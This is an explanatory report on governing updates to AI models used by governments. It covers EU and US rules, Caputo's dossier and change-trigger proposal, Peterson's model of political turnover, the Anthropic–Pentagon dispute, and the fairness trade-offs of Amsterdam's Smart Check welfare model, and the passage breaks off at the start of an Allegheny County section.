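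The supplier chose the 8% limit for the housing benefit model. Technical standards will guide such choices, because the Act presumes that a provider who follows the official European standards meets the requirements they cover. The Commission requests these standards from European standardisation organisations, which are private bodies where industry experts do much of the drafting. A standard may explain how to measure false positives across groups but let the supplier decide what rate is acceptable.

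The European Parliament helped write the Act's requirements, but it doesn't vote on the standards. Under a 2012 regulation, it can object that a standard fails to meet the law's requirements, but the Commission decides what to do about the objection. Parliament has more power over delegated acts, which the Commission can use to change the list of high-risk uses, among other things. Parliament has three months to block a delegated act and can extend that by another three. National parliaments have no formal vote on standards or delegated acts.

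The July regulation also affects how easily others can check the limits. The Commission can no longer impose a binding template for suppliers' monitoring plans and must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Suppliers can therefore adapt their plans to each system, but the results may be harder to compare. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay.

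A national parliament can still decide what its own agencies may buy and use. It could write maximum error rates into benefits law or make funding depend on them, and require the benefits office to publish the results for each group after every retraining. Members would then debate whether an 8% error rate is acceptable before the office uses the model on any applicant, and could debate it again if a rate came close to the limit. Some American proposals would go further and treat certain AI updates as rule changes, which an agency must normally open to public comment.

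## United States proposals to review AI updates as changes of rule

In the United States, a federal agency must usually publish a proposed change to a binding rule, invite comments and respond to significant objections. But retraining the AI model that applies the rule may change who gets a benefit without any of these steps. Nicholas Caputo, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that the more important updates should go through a similar process.

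The proposal could affect many systems. Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the high-impact uses.

### What agencies must report and test

The inventory leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies' national security uses. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf products together instead of listing each one, unless a use is high-impact. Some of the inventory's growth since 2024 comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from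 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects.

The inventory is also a poor guide to how systems change. Some entries have no unique identifier, so readers can't reliably follow them from one year to the next. In *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the Washington think tank Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 lists.

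OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the rules for high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, even if an official makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that AI for deciding benefit claims or detecting benefit fraud is high-impact.

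Before deploying such a system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for harm and changes, train the staff who use it, and offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

M-25-21 also covers updates. It defines a "significant modification" as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier tests, training or documents misleading. Agencies must explain in the impact assessment how they will reassess the system after such an update. The EU doesn't count changes that the supplier planned in the first assessment as substantial modifications, whereas OMB's definition depends on the update's effect, which the agency itself judges.

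The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements, for example if meeting it would seriously impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency merely for skipping a test.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed results. Veterans Affairs completed the new entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and the independent review was unfinished.

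### What Congress can check

Congress requires the inventories by law, but OMB is the only office agencies must report to. For anything more, members depend largely on hearings, the agencies' inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In one review, the GAO compared 23 agencies' inventories with the requirements and made 35 recommendations. In another, it examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies.

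These checks can reveal basic failures. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, which the GAO said limited congressional oversight. The agency published its first inventory in March 2026. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that six months later, the agency's inspector general was still asking it to classify high-impact uses better.

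Auditors also need standards to audit against. Collins (2026) reports in *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* that the GAO found OMB hadn't clearly explained how agencies should evaluate and audit AI that handles sensitive information. Caputo's proposal is meant to show how recent retraining changed decisions, which a committee can't learn from a review of inventories, guidance or purchasing.

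### The dossier and the trigger

Caputo starts from what he calls the "capability-accountability trap". Governments need expertise to deal with complex technology, but expertise makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to understand. He traces the problem to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Judges who couldn't assess the experts' conclusions learned to check instead whether an agency had followed proper procedures, such as keeping a record and giving reasons.

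Those procedures have accumulated. A recent revision of the air quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments. The Supreme Court has also reduced the independence of expert agencies. In 2024 it ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' interpretations of law, and in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled the precedent that let Congress protect agency leaders from dismissal by the president. Caputo thinks these rulings make it clearer who is responsible but weaken the government's ability to solve technical problems. He would rather make complex decisions easier to check.

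His first proposal is a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency relies on to make rules or decide cases. It would describe:

- what the system does, and whether officials really use their discretion to depart from it
- its data, its test results for different groups and its known weaknesses
- how the agency will detect drift, and what would prompt a review
- who can authorise changes
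- what the supplier lets the agency inspect

The dossier would include a change log recording each retraining, new data source or other alteration, and the reason for it. Agencies would document high-stakes systems in more detail. The dossier would become part of the administrative record, the file a court examines when it reviews an agency's decision, so a claimant could challenge gaps in the dossier. The duty to keep the log would have to be explicit, because the National Archives advised in August 2026 that agencies' use of AI doesn't automatically create federal records (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*).

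An update would need further process if it were a material change, which Caputo would judge by four factors:

- **Outcomes:** whether approval or refusal rates move by more than a limit set in advance.
- **Reasoning:** whether different factors now drive the results.
- **Populations:** whether the update affects some groups differently, even if overall accuracy improves.
- **Architecture:** whether the agency has replaced the type of model instead of retraining the existing one.

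After a material change, Caputo would have the agency update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects, which is less than the full comment procedure for new rules. But he also argues that an update that materially alters the standard an agency applies amends its rule, so the agency must follow the usual procedure for amendments. He says the requirements should grow with the significance of the change but doesn't say exactly when notice is no longer enough.

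### Deference to audit

Courts would also adopt "deference to audit". A judge would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had kept the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests had missed.

Caputo would combine three kinds of auditor. Units inside agencies know the systems best but may share the developers' blind spots. The GAO and inspectors general would provide outside checks, perhaps with technical standards from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. A central office, possibly within OMB, would review the systems with the greatest effect on people. All would need more technical staff.

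If an agency broke the law, a court could cancel its decisions or leave them in force while the agency reconsiders them. Caputo often prefers the second option for systems that handle huge numbers of claims, because cancelling every decision could leave millions of people waiting. Judges could also order a particular fix, require outside audits, or let the claimant's experts see a supplier's trade secrets in confidence.

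Caputo also wants Congress to have its own AI tools. Agencies would put each major rule and its supporting documents in a database, and committee staff could ask which assumptions drive a cost estimate or how the estimate would change under different ones. The tool could also alert members to developments they care about. If it covered change logs too, staff could ask which updates had reduced approvals for a particular group. But the tool would depend on the agencies' own records, and Caputo acknowledges that it couldn't make members want to oversee an agency.

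### A retrained disability model

Suppose an agency uses a model to decide 10,000 disability claims. The old version relies mostly on work history, such as records of why the claimant left past jobs. After retraining, the model relies mostly on medical evidence.

| Strong evidence in the file | Claimants | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work history and medical | 3,000 | Approves | Approves |
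| Work history only | 1,000 | Approves | Refuses |
| Medical only | 1,000 | Refuses | Approves |
| Neither | 5,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

Both versions approve 4,000 of 10,000 claims (40%), but 2,000 people get a different result. Checking only the approval rate and the architecture would not reveal this, because both are the same. The reasoning has clearly changed, so the update should count as material. It may also affect groups differently. If 600 of the 1,000 people who lose the benefit live in rural areas with few specialists, but only 200 of the 1,000 who gain it do, then 400 fewer rural claimants receive it.

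Notice would help claimants here, because someone who had planned to send only employment records could get a doctor's report first. But it wouldn't show which version is right. If the law requires medical evidence, the old version was wrongly approving 1,000 people and refusing another 1,000 who may have qualified.

To detect a change in reasoning, Caputo suggests running the same test cases through both versions and comparing the activity inside their neural networks. The comparison may be hard to interpret, because retraining can rearrange a network without changing which evidence matters. A simpler test is to remove the medical evidence from a file and see how much each version's score changes.

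The change log would also help a court choose a remedy. Setting aside every decision the new version made would reopen 10,000 claims, including 4,000 approvals. If the agency had kept a copy of the old version, a judge could order it to reconsider only the claims of the 1,000 people who lost out because of the update.

### Who sets the thresholds

Caputo wants agencies to know the limits on outcomes in advance but doesn't settle who should set them. Agencies would have a reason to prefer loose limits, and they already have a lot of discretion in classifying their systems. Brookings identified 32 uses that agencies had treated as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of these uses, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

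That may be correct in some cases, and the definition of high-impact AI had become narrower between the two inventories, but further guidance can narrow it again. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). M-25-21, however, presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact. Congress could avoid some of this narrowing by writing limits for particular benefits into law.

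Small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them exceeding the limit, as in the housing benefit example under the EU rules. Comparing each version with the last one that went through the full process would catch this. Caputo's factors are flexible enough for a court to consider small changes together, but someone would have to bring a case first.

### Whether audits would become paperwork

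Caputo accepts that his proposal could add to the procedure he criticises, but he answers that an agency can reuse an audit across many decisions. A $300,000 audit would cost 30 cents a claim for a system that decides a million claims, and $30 a claim for one that decides 10,000. Repeating the audit for every quarterly version would quadruple the annual cost. Caputo says the plan will have failed if auditing costs rise in step with the systems' complexity.

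Early experience with M-25-21 gives some reason for doubt. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risks. It also counted only 160 full-time federal job listings since the start of 2025 that explicitly required AI expertise. Agencies short of experts may fill in forms without much testing, and if courts defer to audits, a weak one could help protect a bad model. Automated tests that auditors can repeat after each update would help if someone has the time and authority to act on the results.

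### Whether courts would accept it

An obvious obstacle is *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court barred judges from requiring public comment on changes to interpretive rules, which explain how an agency reads the law, unless the statute requires it. Caputo replies that he would apply the statute's existing process only when an update changes the standard itself. That is plausible if the model decides claims alone, but if it only advises an official, the government can argue that the rule is the same and the official merely has better evidence.

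Deference to audit fits the Court's recent rulings better than it may seem, because the 2024 decision withdrew deference on questions of law, while an audit mostly concerns technical matters such as error rates. In the disability example, auditors can measure how much weight the model gives to medical evidence, but a judge would have to decide whether the law allows that weight. Congress could remove much of the uncertainty by putting the dossier and the trigger into a statute, which would also give claimants the rights that M-25-21 does not provide.

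### When clear criteria help a later government

Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers warns in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) that stable criteria and good records, which help today's overseers detect abuse, may also show a later government acting in bad faith what will pass review. In his mathematical model, officials build an AI-assisted review process in good faith, without knowing who will inherit it. The process either passes a proposed government action or flags it. A later government can revise legally ambiguous actions until they pass.

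The scale x is the share of official decisions that go through the process, and the codification s is how standardised and repeatable its judgments are, from 0 to 1. Safeguards are r. If a bad-faith government takes power, its chance of finding a harmful action that passes is

p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η × x × s))

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists even without a standardised process, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit what they learn from it. Better safeguards lower both. Such a government can also break the law openly, which succeeds with probability F₀. Codification lowers F₀ because records make open abuse easier to detect. The chance that at least one route succeeds is F = 1 − (1 − F₀)(1 − p).

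The table uses invented values for F₀, with x = 0.8, μ₀ = 0.1 and η = 1.

| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds (F₀) | Abuse that passes review succeeds (p) | Either succeeds (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 39% | 58% |
| 1 | 20% | 59% | 67% |

The codification does a lot of good in its first half but net harm in its second. Peterson proves that this reversal can happen if each extra step does less to deter open abuse. He also finds that pressure to save money can push an agency past a chosen level of risk, because it increases scale, and large systems need standard criteria to keep human reviewers from being overwhelmed. Later governments may undo only part of the codification, since rebuilding the process is expensive.

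His safeguards limit how often political leaders can put proposals through the process, separate the people who evaluate proposals from those who carry them out, and let courts or other bodies reverse abuses quickly. If they halved η in the example, the risk at full codification would fall from 67% to 51%. He also distinguishes records that help outside overseers from standardisation that helps insiders, and his model supports such records without reservation.

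This result is theoretical, and Peterson offers predictions but no data. He also acknowledges that clearer rules could remove the effect if they shrank the grey area fast enough. Still, the concern applies to Caputo's trigger, because a government hostile to a disability benefit could keep each cut below a known limit. Comparing versions over several years would make this harder, as would letting the GAO choose some test cases and keep them from the agency's leaders.

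### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also influence a model that the government uses. This became a legal issue in 2026 after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Government Executive reports that the administration also ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with Anthropic and stop using its software. Claude appears 25 times in the 2025 inventory, mostly under the State Department and the health department.

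Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

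The majority's concern could apply to any supplier that keeps the power to update a model. An agency can reduce the risk by using a fixed version and checking that the supplier hasn't replaced it, but that version will still reflect the supplier's earlier choices about what the model refuses to do. Caputo would have agencies negotiate rights to audit the model and to move to another supplier, and develop their own systems for the most sensitive work. These measures would give the executive more control over its suppliers, but they wouldn't increase Congress's control over the executive.

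Congress could itself set limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and those limits would apply no matter which company supplied the model. But it would have trouble checking compliance through the existing rules for civilian AI, because the Pentagon doesn't have to list its AI uses in the inventory and M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems.

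## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the choice of parameters

To approve updates within limits, as the EU allows and Caputo proposes for the United States, somebody must choose those limits. Officials in Amsterdam spent several years on such choices. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, tried it on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it later that year.

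The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains their methods. The city gave the journalists its code and documents after a public records request. Data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the figures largely match the city's internal reports.

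### How Smart Check selected applications

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city cared less about catching fraudsters than about keeping people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, reports that officials expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

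Normally a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to select the applications to investigate in the caseworker's place. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up separate contributions from the inputs so that staff can see what raised a score.

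People still made the decisions. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three steps after the model flagged an application: one official checked whether it needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff to resist automation bias.

### The target and the training data

The first value judgement was the choice of target, or what the model should predict. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that a model meant to find fraud won't find more of it if it predicts honest mistakes instead, however accurate it is. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "worth investigating", which covered both fraud and honest mistakes. That suited the aim of preventing debt, because an honest mistake can also leave someone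 owing money. But the label recorded officials' judgement of what deserved investigation, which the city admitted was subjective.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the training data covered only people whom officials had already found suspicious. Reviewers had judged more than half of these cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model could learn that bias.

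Random checks would give a more representative sample, but they also involve a choice about who bears the burden. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. At that rate, 1,000 random investigations would find about 30 frauds and disturb about 970 other people. Some of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in and around the Dutch public sector said inspectors see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

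### Choosing a fairness measure

Lighthouse Reports compared four ways of measuring whether the original model treated groups equally.

| Measure | What it divides | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags by everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags by all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags by everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
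| False positive rate | Wrong flags by people whose applications were in order | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the opposite, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the false positive share because it believed that needless investigations do harm and that every group should bear that burden equally. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

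The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones by the city's measure, the false positive share, and 1.7 times as often by the false positive rate. The share is calculated over everyone in the group, including people whose applications did have problems, while the rate is calculated only over people whose applications had none. An honest applicant who wants to know her own risk therefore needs the false positive rate. Judging from the figures, reviewers considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. That left proportionally fewer non-Dutch applicants whom the model could wrongly flag, so the gap looks smaller on the city's measure.

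The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts investigated the flagged ones again, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. The city had also examined its caseworkers' selections, a comparison that agencies rarely make, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

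### The correction and its side effects

The data scientists corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which makes some past cases count for more than others. For example, the data might contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them with that label. If each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, the labelled and unlabelled applicants carry equal weight. Giving labelled Western applicants a weight of 1.25 and the rest 0.83 does the same for that group, so nationality no longer predicts the label.

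After the correction, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the false discovery rate had grown. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap had grown too, but the city hadn't tested for bias based on parenthood.

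Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that equal averages can hide unequal treatment within a group. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of migrant men and 15% of migrant women, and the group had equal numbers of each, the average for migrants would be 10%. That could match the Dutch average even though migrant women were wrongly flagged three times as often as migrant men.

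Weerts argues that if some old labels reflect prejudice, the data don't show which ones, so reweighting reduces the influence of sound and unsound decisions alike. None of the 14 professionals she interviewed used such correction methods, and several were reluctant to. She prefers to find the cause first and then fix it, which may mean collecting better labels or choosing a different outcome for the model to predict.

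### Why the measures conflict

Part of the trade-off is mathematical. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 20% of applications in group A and 10% in group B have real problems. In each group, the model catches half of the problems, and half of its flags are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with problems | 200 | 100 |
| Problems caught | 100 | 50 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |
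| Applications in order | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 5.6% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, yet an honest person in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The general relation, with b as the share of applications that have problems, is

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × share of problems caught × (share of flags wrong ÷ share of flags right)

If b differs between groups and the other two terms are above zero and each the same across groups, the false positive rates must differ. De Unánue and Sobrino cite proofs of such conflicts by Chouldechova (2017) and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), and conclude that choosing among the measures is a political task.

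The city could equalise the rates in this example by wrongly flagging about 62 more people in group B. Weerts calls this "levelling down", because it makes one group worse off without helping the other. The city could instead flag fewer people in group A, but unless the model improved, it would then catch fewer of that group's problems.

The mathematics does not show that reducing one kind of bias always increases another, although Lighthouse Reports suggests this when it compares the trade-off to whack-a-mole. If 90% of the flags in the example were right instead of 50%, the false positive rates would fall in both groups, to 1.4% in group A and 0.6% in group B. The gap would shrink from 6.9 percentage points to 0.8, but group A's rate would still be 2.25 times group B's. Someone would have to decide whether the difference or the ratio matters more. An interviewee raised a similar concern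 with Weerts, noting that selection rates of 25% and 30% can be reported as a gap of five percentage points or of 20%.

The groups' shares of real problems are also uncertain, because they come from past investigations. If officials recorded too many problems in group A, part of its higher false positive rate results from bad data rather than mathematical necessity.

### The threshold and the number of investigations

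Smart Check sent applications with a score above 0.56 for investigation. A threshold like this implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that an application has a problem. Investigating it risks a false positive, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Officials should investigate when the second amount is larger, which works out as

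p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a needless investigation counts as 1 and a missed problem as 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.20. If a missed problem counts as 9, the threshold falls to 0.10. These weights cover money, but also the distress of a home visit and the debt that may follow an overpayment, so they cannot come from a data set.

An invented example with 10,000 applications, about 600 of which have a problem, shows what is at stake:

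| Threshold | Investigations | Problems found | People investigated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 0.20 | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| 0.10 | 1,200 | 330 | 870 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.10 finds 90 more problems but also leads to 510 more needless investigations, or nearly six for each additional problem found. That is worthwhile if missing a problem is nine times as bad as a needless investigation, but not if it is four times as bad.

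The formula works only if the scores are true probabilities, and Smart Check's probably weren't, because problems were so common in its training data. Among 100 training cases scored at 0.56, about 56 would have a problem and 44 would not. If half of all training cases had a problem but only 7% of ordinary applications do, the 56 scales down to about 8 and the 44 scales up to about 82. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a probability of roughly 9%. A city that investigates at 9% treats a missed problem as about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. There is no sign in the published accounts that anyone in Amsterdam chose that ratio.

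A city can also set the threshold according to how many cases its investigators can handle, as the national benefits office did. The budget then determines how many people face a needless investigation. De Unánue and Sobrino therefore treat the number of cases an agency acts on as a political decision and judge a model by its results among those cases rather than by its overall accuracy.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

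Between April and August 2023 the city scored nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with consequences for the applicants. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The newsroom thinks the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but found the reversal harder to explain.

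The city's own account, a project summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable to the model. It reports that in a final evaluation Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The summary gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports worked from counts for each group. Sources differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with the old method is uncertain in both accounts.

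The "inconclusive" finding on bias is plausible for a pilot of this size. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a relative gap of 22%. A gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing. A longer pilot could have shown whether the model was biased, but it would have exposed more applicants to a model that might discriminate.

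In early November de Zwart recommended ending the project, arguing that the city hadn't shown enough need for the model to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because he couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The decision came within about eight months of the pilot's start, whereas the national childcare benefits model ran for more than six years. Amsterdam could act quickly because it had tested for bias from the beginning and made fairness a condition for continuing.

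When the city stopped the model, it returned the selection to caseworkers, whose choices it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias in the manual process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the advantages the city expected before the pilot, such as more equal treatment.

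### What the Participation Council changed

Officials presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in autumn 2021. The council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after three meetings, it advised the city to stop the project. It argued that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a small share of irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

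The city removed age and some other inputs but continued with the project. The members had influenced a parameter but could not decide whether the model should exist. De Koning doubted that they would ever have approved it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the group had distrusted the plan from the start and had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

Openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation crucial to the project, which is fair with regard to the inputs. The council also warned of discrimination two months before the city ran the initial model in May 2022 and found heavy bias. But its advice to stop had no visible effect for 20 months, and the city discontinued the council as of 2024.

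Research on participation offers little firmer evidence. Weerts's interviews, held between July and September 2025, showed that several organisations discuss these choices in mixed teams of lawyers, data staff and subject experts. The professionals interviewed wanted guidance on what information such a discussion needs and how to include everyone with a stake in it. Most discussions take place in private, so organisations can't learn from one another. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues that systems like Smart Check work only if people accept them. That is a reason to involve the people affected, but acceptance doesn't prove that the resulting parameters are better.

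### Who should choose

Officials and data scientists know the data best and can work out what each option would do. But several of Weerts's interviewees said that weighing a model's benefits against unequal effects shouldn't be left to them, and some felt their organisations did leave it to them. De Unánue and Sobrino propose that data scientists set out the options and their consequences, and that the people politically responsible choose among them.

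The national parliament is the natural body to decide which inputs to forbid and what happens to people who were overpaid. Its repayment rules affect the choice of threshold, because a harsher rule makes a missed overpayment more costly for the applicant. Amsterdam's spokesperson complained that national law obliges cities to punish people. But a threshold written into national law would work badly, because a score of 0.56 can mean different things in two cities' models.

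An elected city council can choose the cost ratio, the fairness measure and the investigation budget together. Amsterdam's council had little chance to do so. Members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, shortly before the pilot, and Elisabeth IJmker of the Green Party felt that the city was informing them rather than asking them to decide. They held a technical session on the model in March 2024 and endorsed the alderman's decision on 17 April, almost five months after he had announced it. A table of thresholds and their consequences, like the invented one above, would have given them options to vote on before the pilot.

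A citizens' panel that includes people who have been investigated could advise on the cost ratio, because they know the harm a false positive does. Recipients and advocates might give that harm more weight than taxpayers or a randomly chosen panel would. Since the advice would depend on who sits on the panel, there is reason to leave the decision to the elected council and require it to respond publicly if it rejects the advice. Panel members are less likely to feel that the city consults them only on details if they can also recommend having no model.

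### Choosing again after retraining

When a model is updated, the same score can correspond to a different probability of fraud, so a fixed threshold may no longer reflect the council's choice. Suppose the council decides that missing a case of fraud is four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, so officials should investigate when the probability of fraud is at least 20%. That probability may correspond to a score of 0.60 in one version and 0.45 in the next. Keeping the threshold at 0.60 would then change the policy without a vote. Officials can recalculate the threshold themselves, but they should publish how many people in each group the new version would wrongly flag.

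The fairness measure also needs to be re-examined, because reweighting Smart Check narrowed one gap but widened another, for parents, a group nobody at the city had thought to examine. A council that saw results only for nationality would have approved the new version without knowing about the wider gap for parents.

The right choice of parameters can also change without any retraining. If parliament softens the repayment rules so that a miss counts as 4 instead of 9, the threshold should rise from 0.10 to 0.20. Some of Weerts's interviewees noted that a new law on who qualifies for welfare makes old labels invalid. They suggested recording the grounds for each past decision so that staff can tell which labels still apply. De Unánue and Sobrino give feedback loops as another reason for regular review.

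### Values that don't fit a formula

Using the cost formula means assuming that officials may trade one person's needless investigation against another's undetected overpayment, as long as the ratio is right. The Participation Council rejected that assumption when it argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Changing a cost from 4 to 9 doesn't answer that objection or De Zwart's, which questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what people will do.

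Compliance with Dutch discrimination law also cannot be measured by a single number. If a seemingly neutral model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, a court asks whether the aim is legitimate, whether the model achieves it, whether a less harmful alternative exists and whether the benefits justify the harm. Weerts stresses that fairness measures can inform this test but never replace it. Her example is treating cash payments as a sign of fraud. Some people find this proportionate, while others think the link is too weak because there are many legitimate reasons to use cash, and statistics cannot settle the disagreement. IJmker described questions such as when profiling is justified as "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

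Those who favour explicit parameters can reply that caseworkers make the same trade-offs without writing them down. When caseworkers flag 7% of applications, they also accept some needless investigations in order to find problems, and nobody has voted on the ratio between the two. This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that removing the model removes the value judgement. It is weaker against a ban on a particular input or use, because a council can forbid the use of nationality without setting such a ratio, even if the ban makes the model less accurate.

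The choice of target may matter more than any of these numbers. De Zwart asked why the city didn't look for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A false positive in such a system would take some of an official's time and might send someone an unnecessary letter. If that harm is given a weight of 1 and leaving an entitled person without the money a weight of 99, it is worth checking anyone with more than a 1% chance of being entitled.

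## Allegheny County's child welfare score and when to override it

Officials will sometimes think the model is wrong about a case, however carefully a council chooses the threshold. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have dealt with such cases since August 2016, when the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool scores reports of child neglect to help screeners decide whether to send an investigator to the family. The county has shared its data with several research teams, so there is unusually good evidence on what happens when officials and a model disagree.

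### How the tool scores a report

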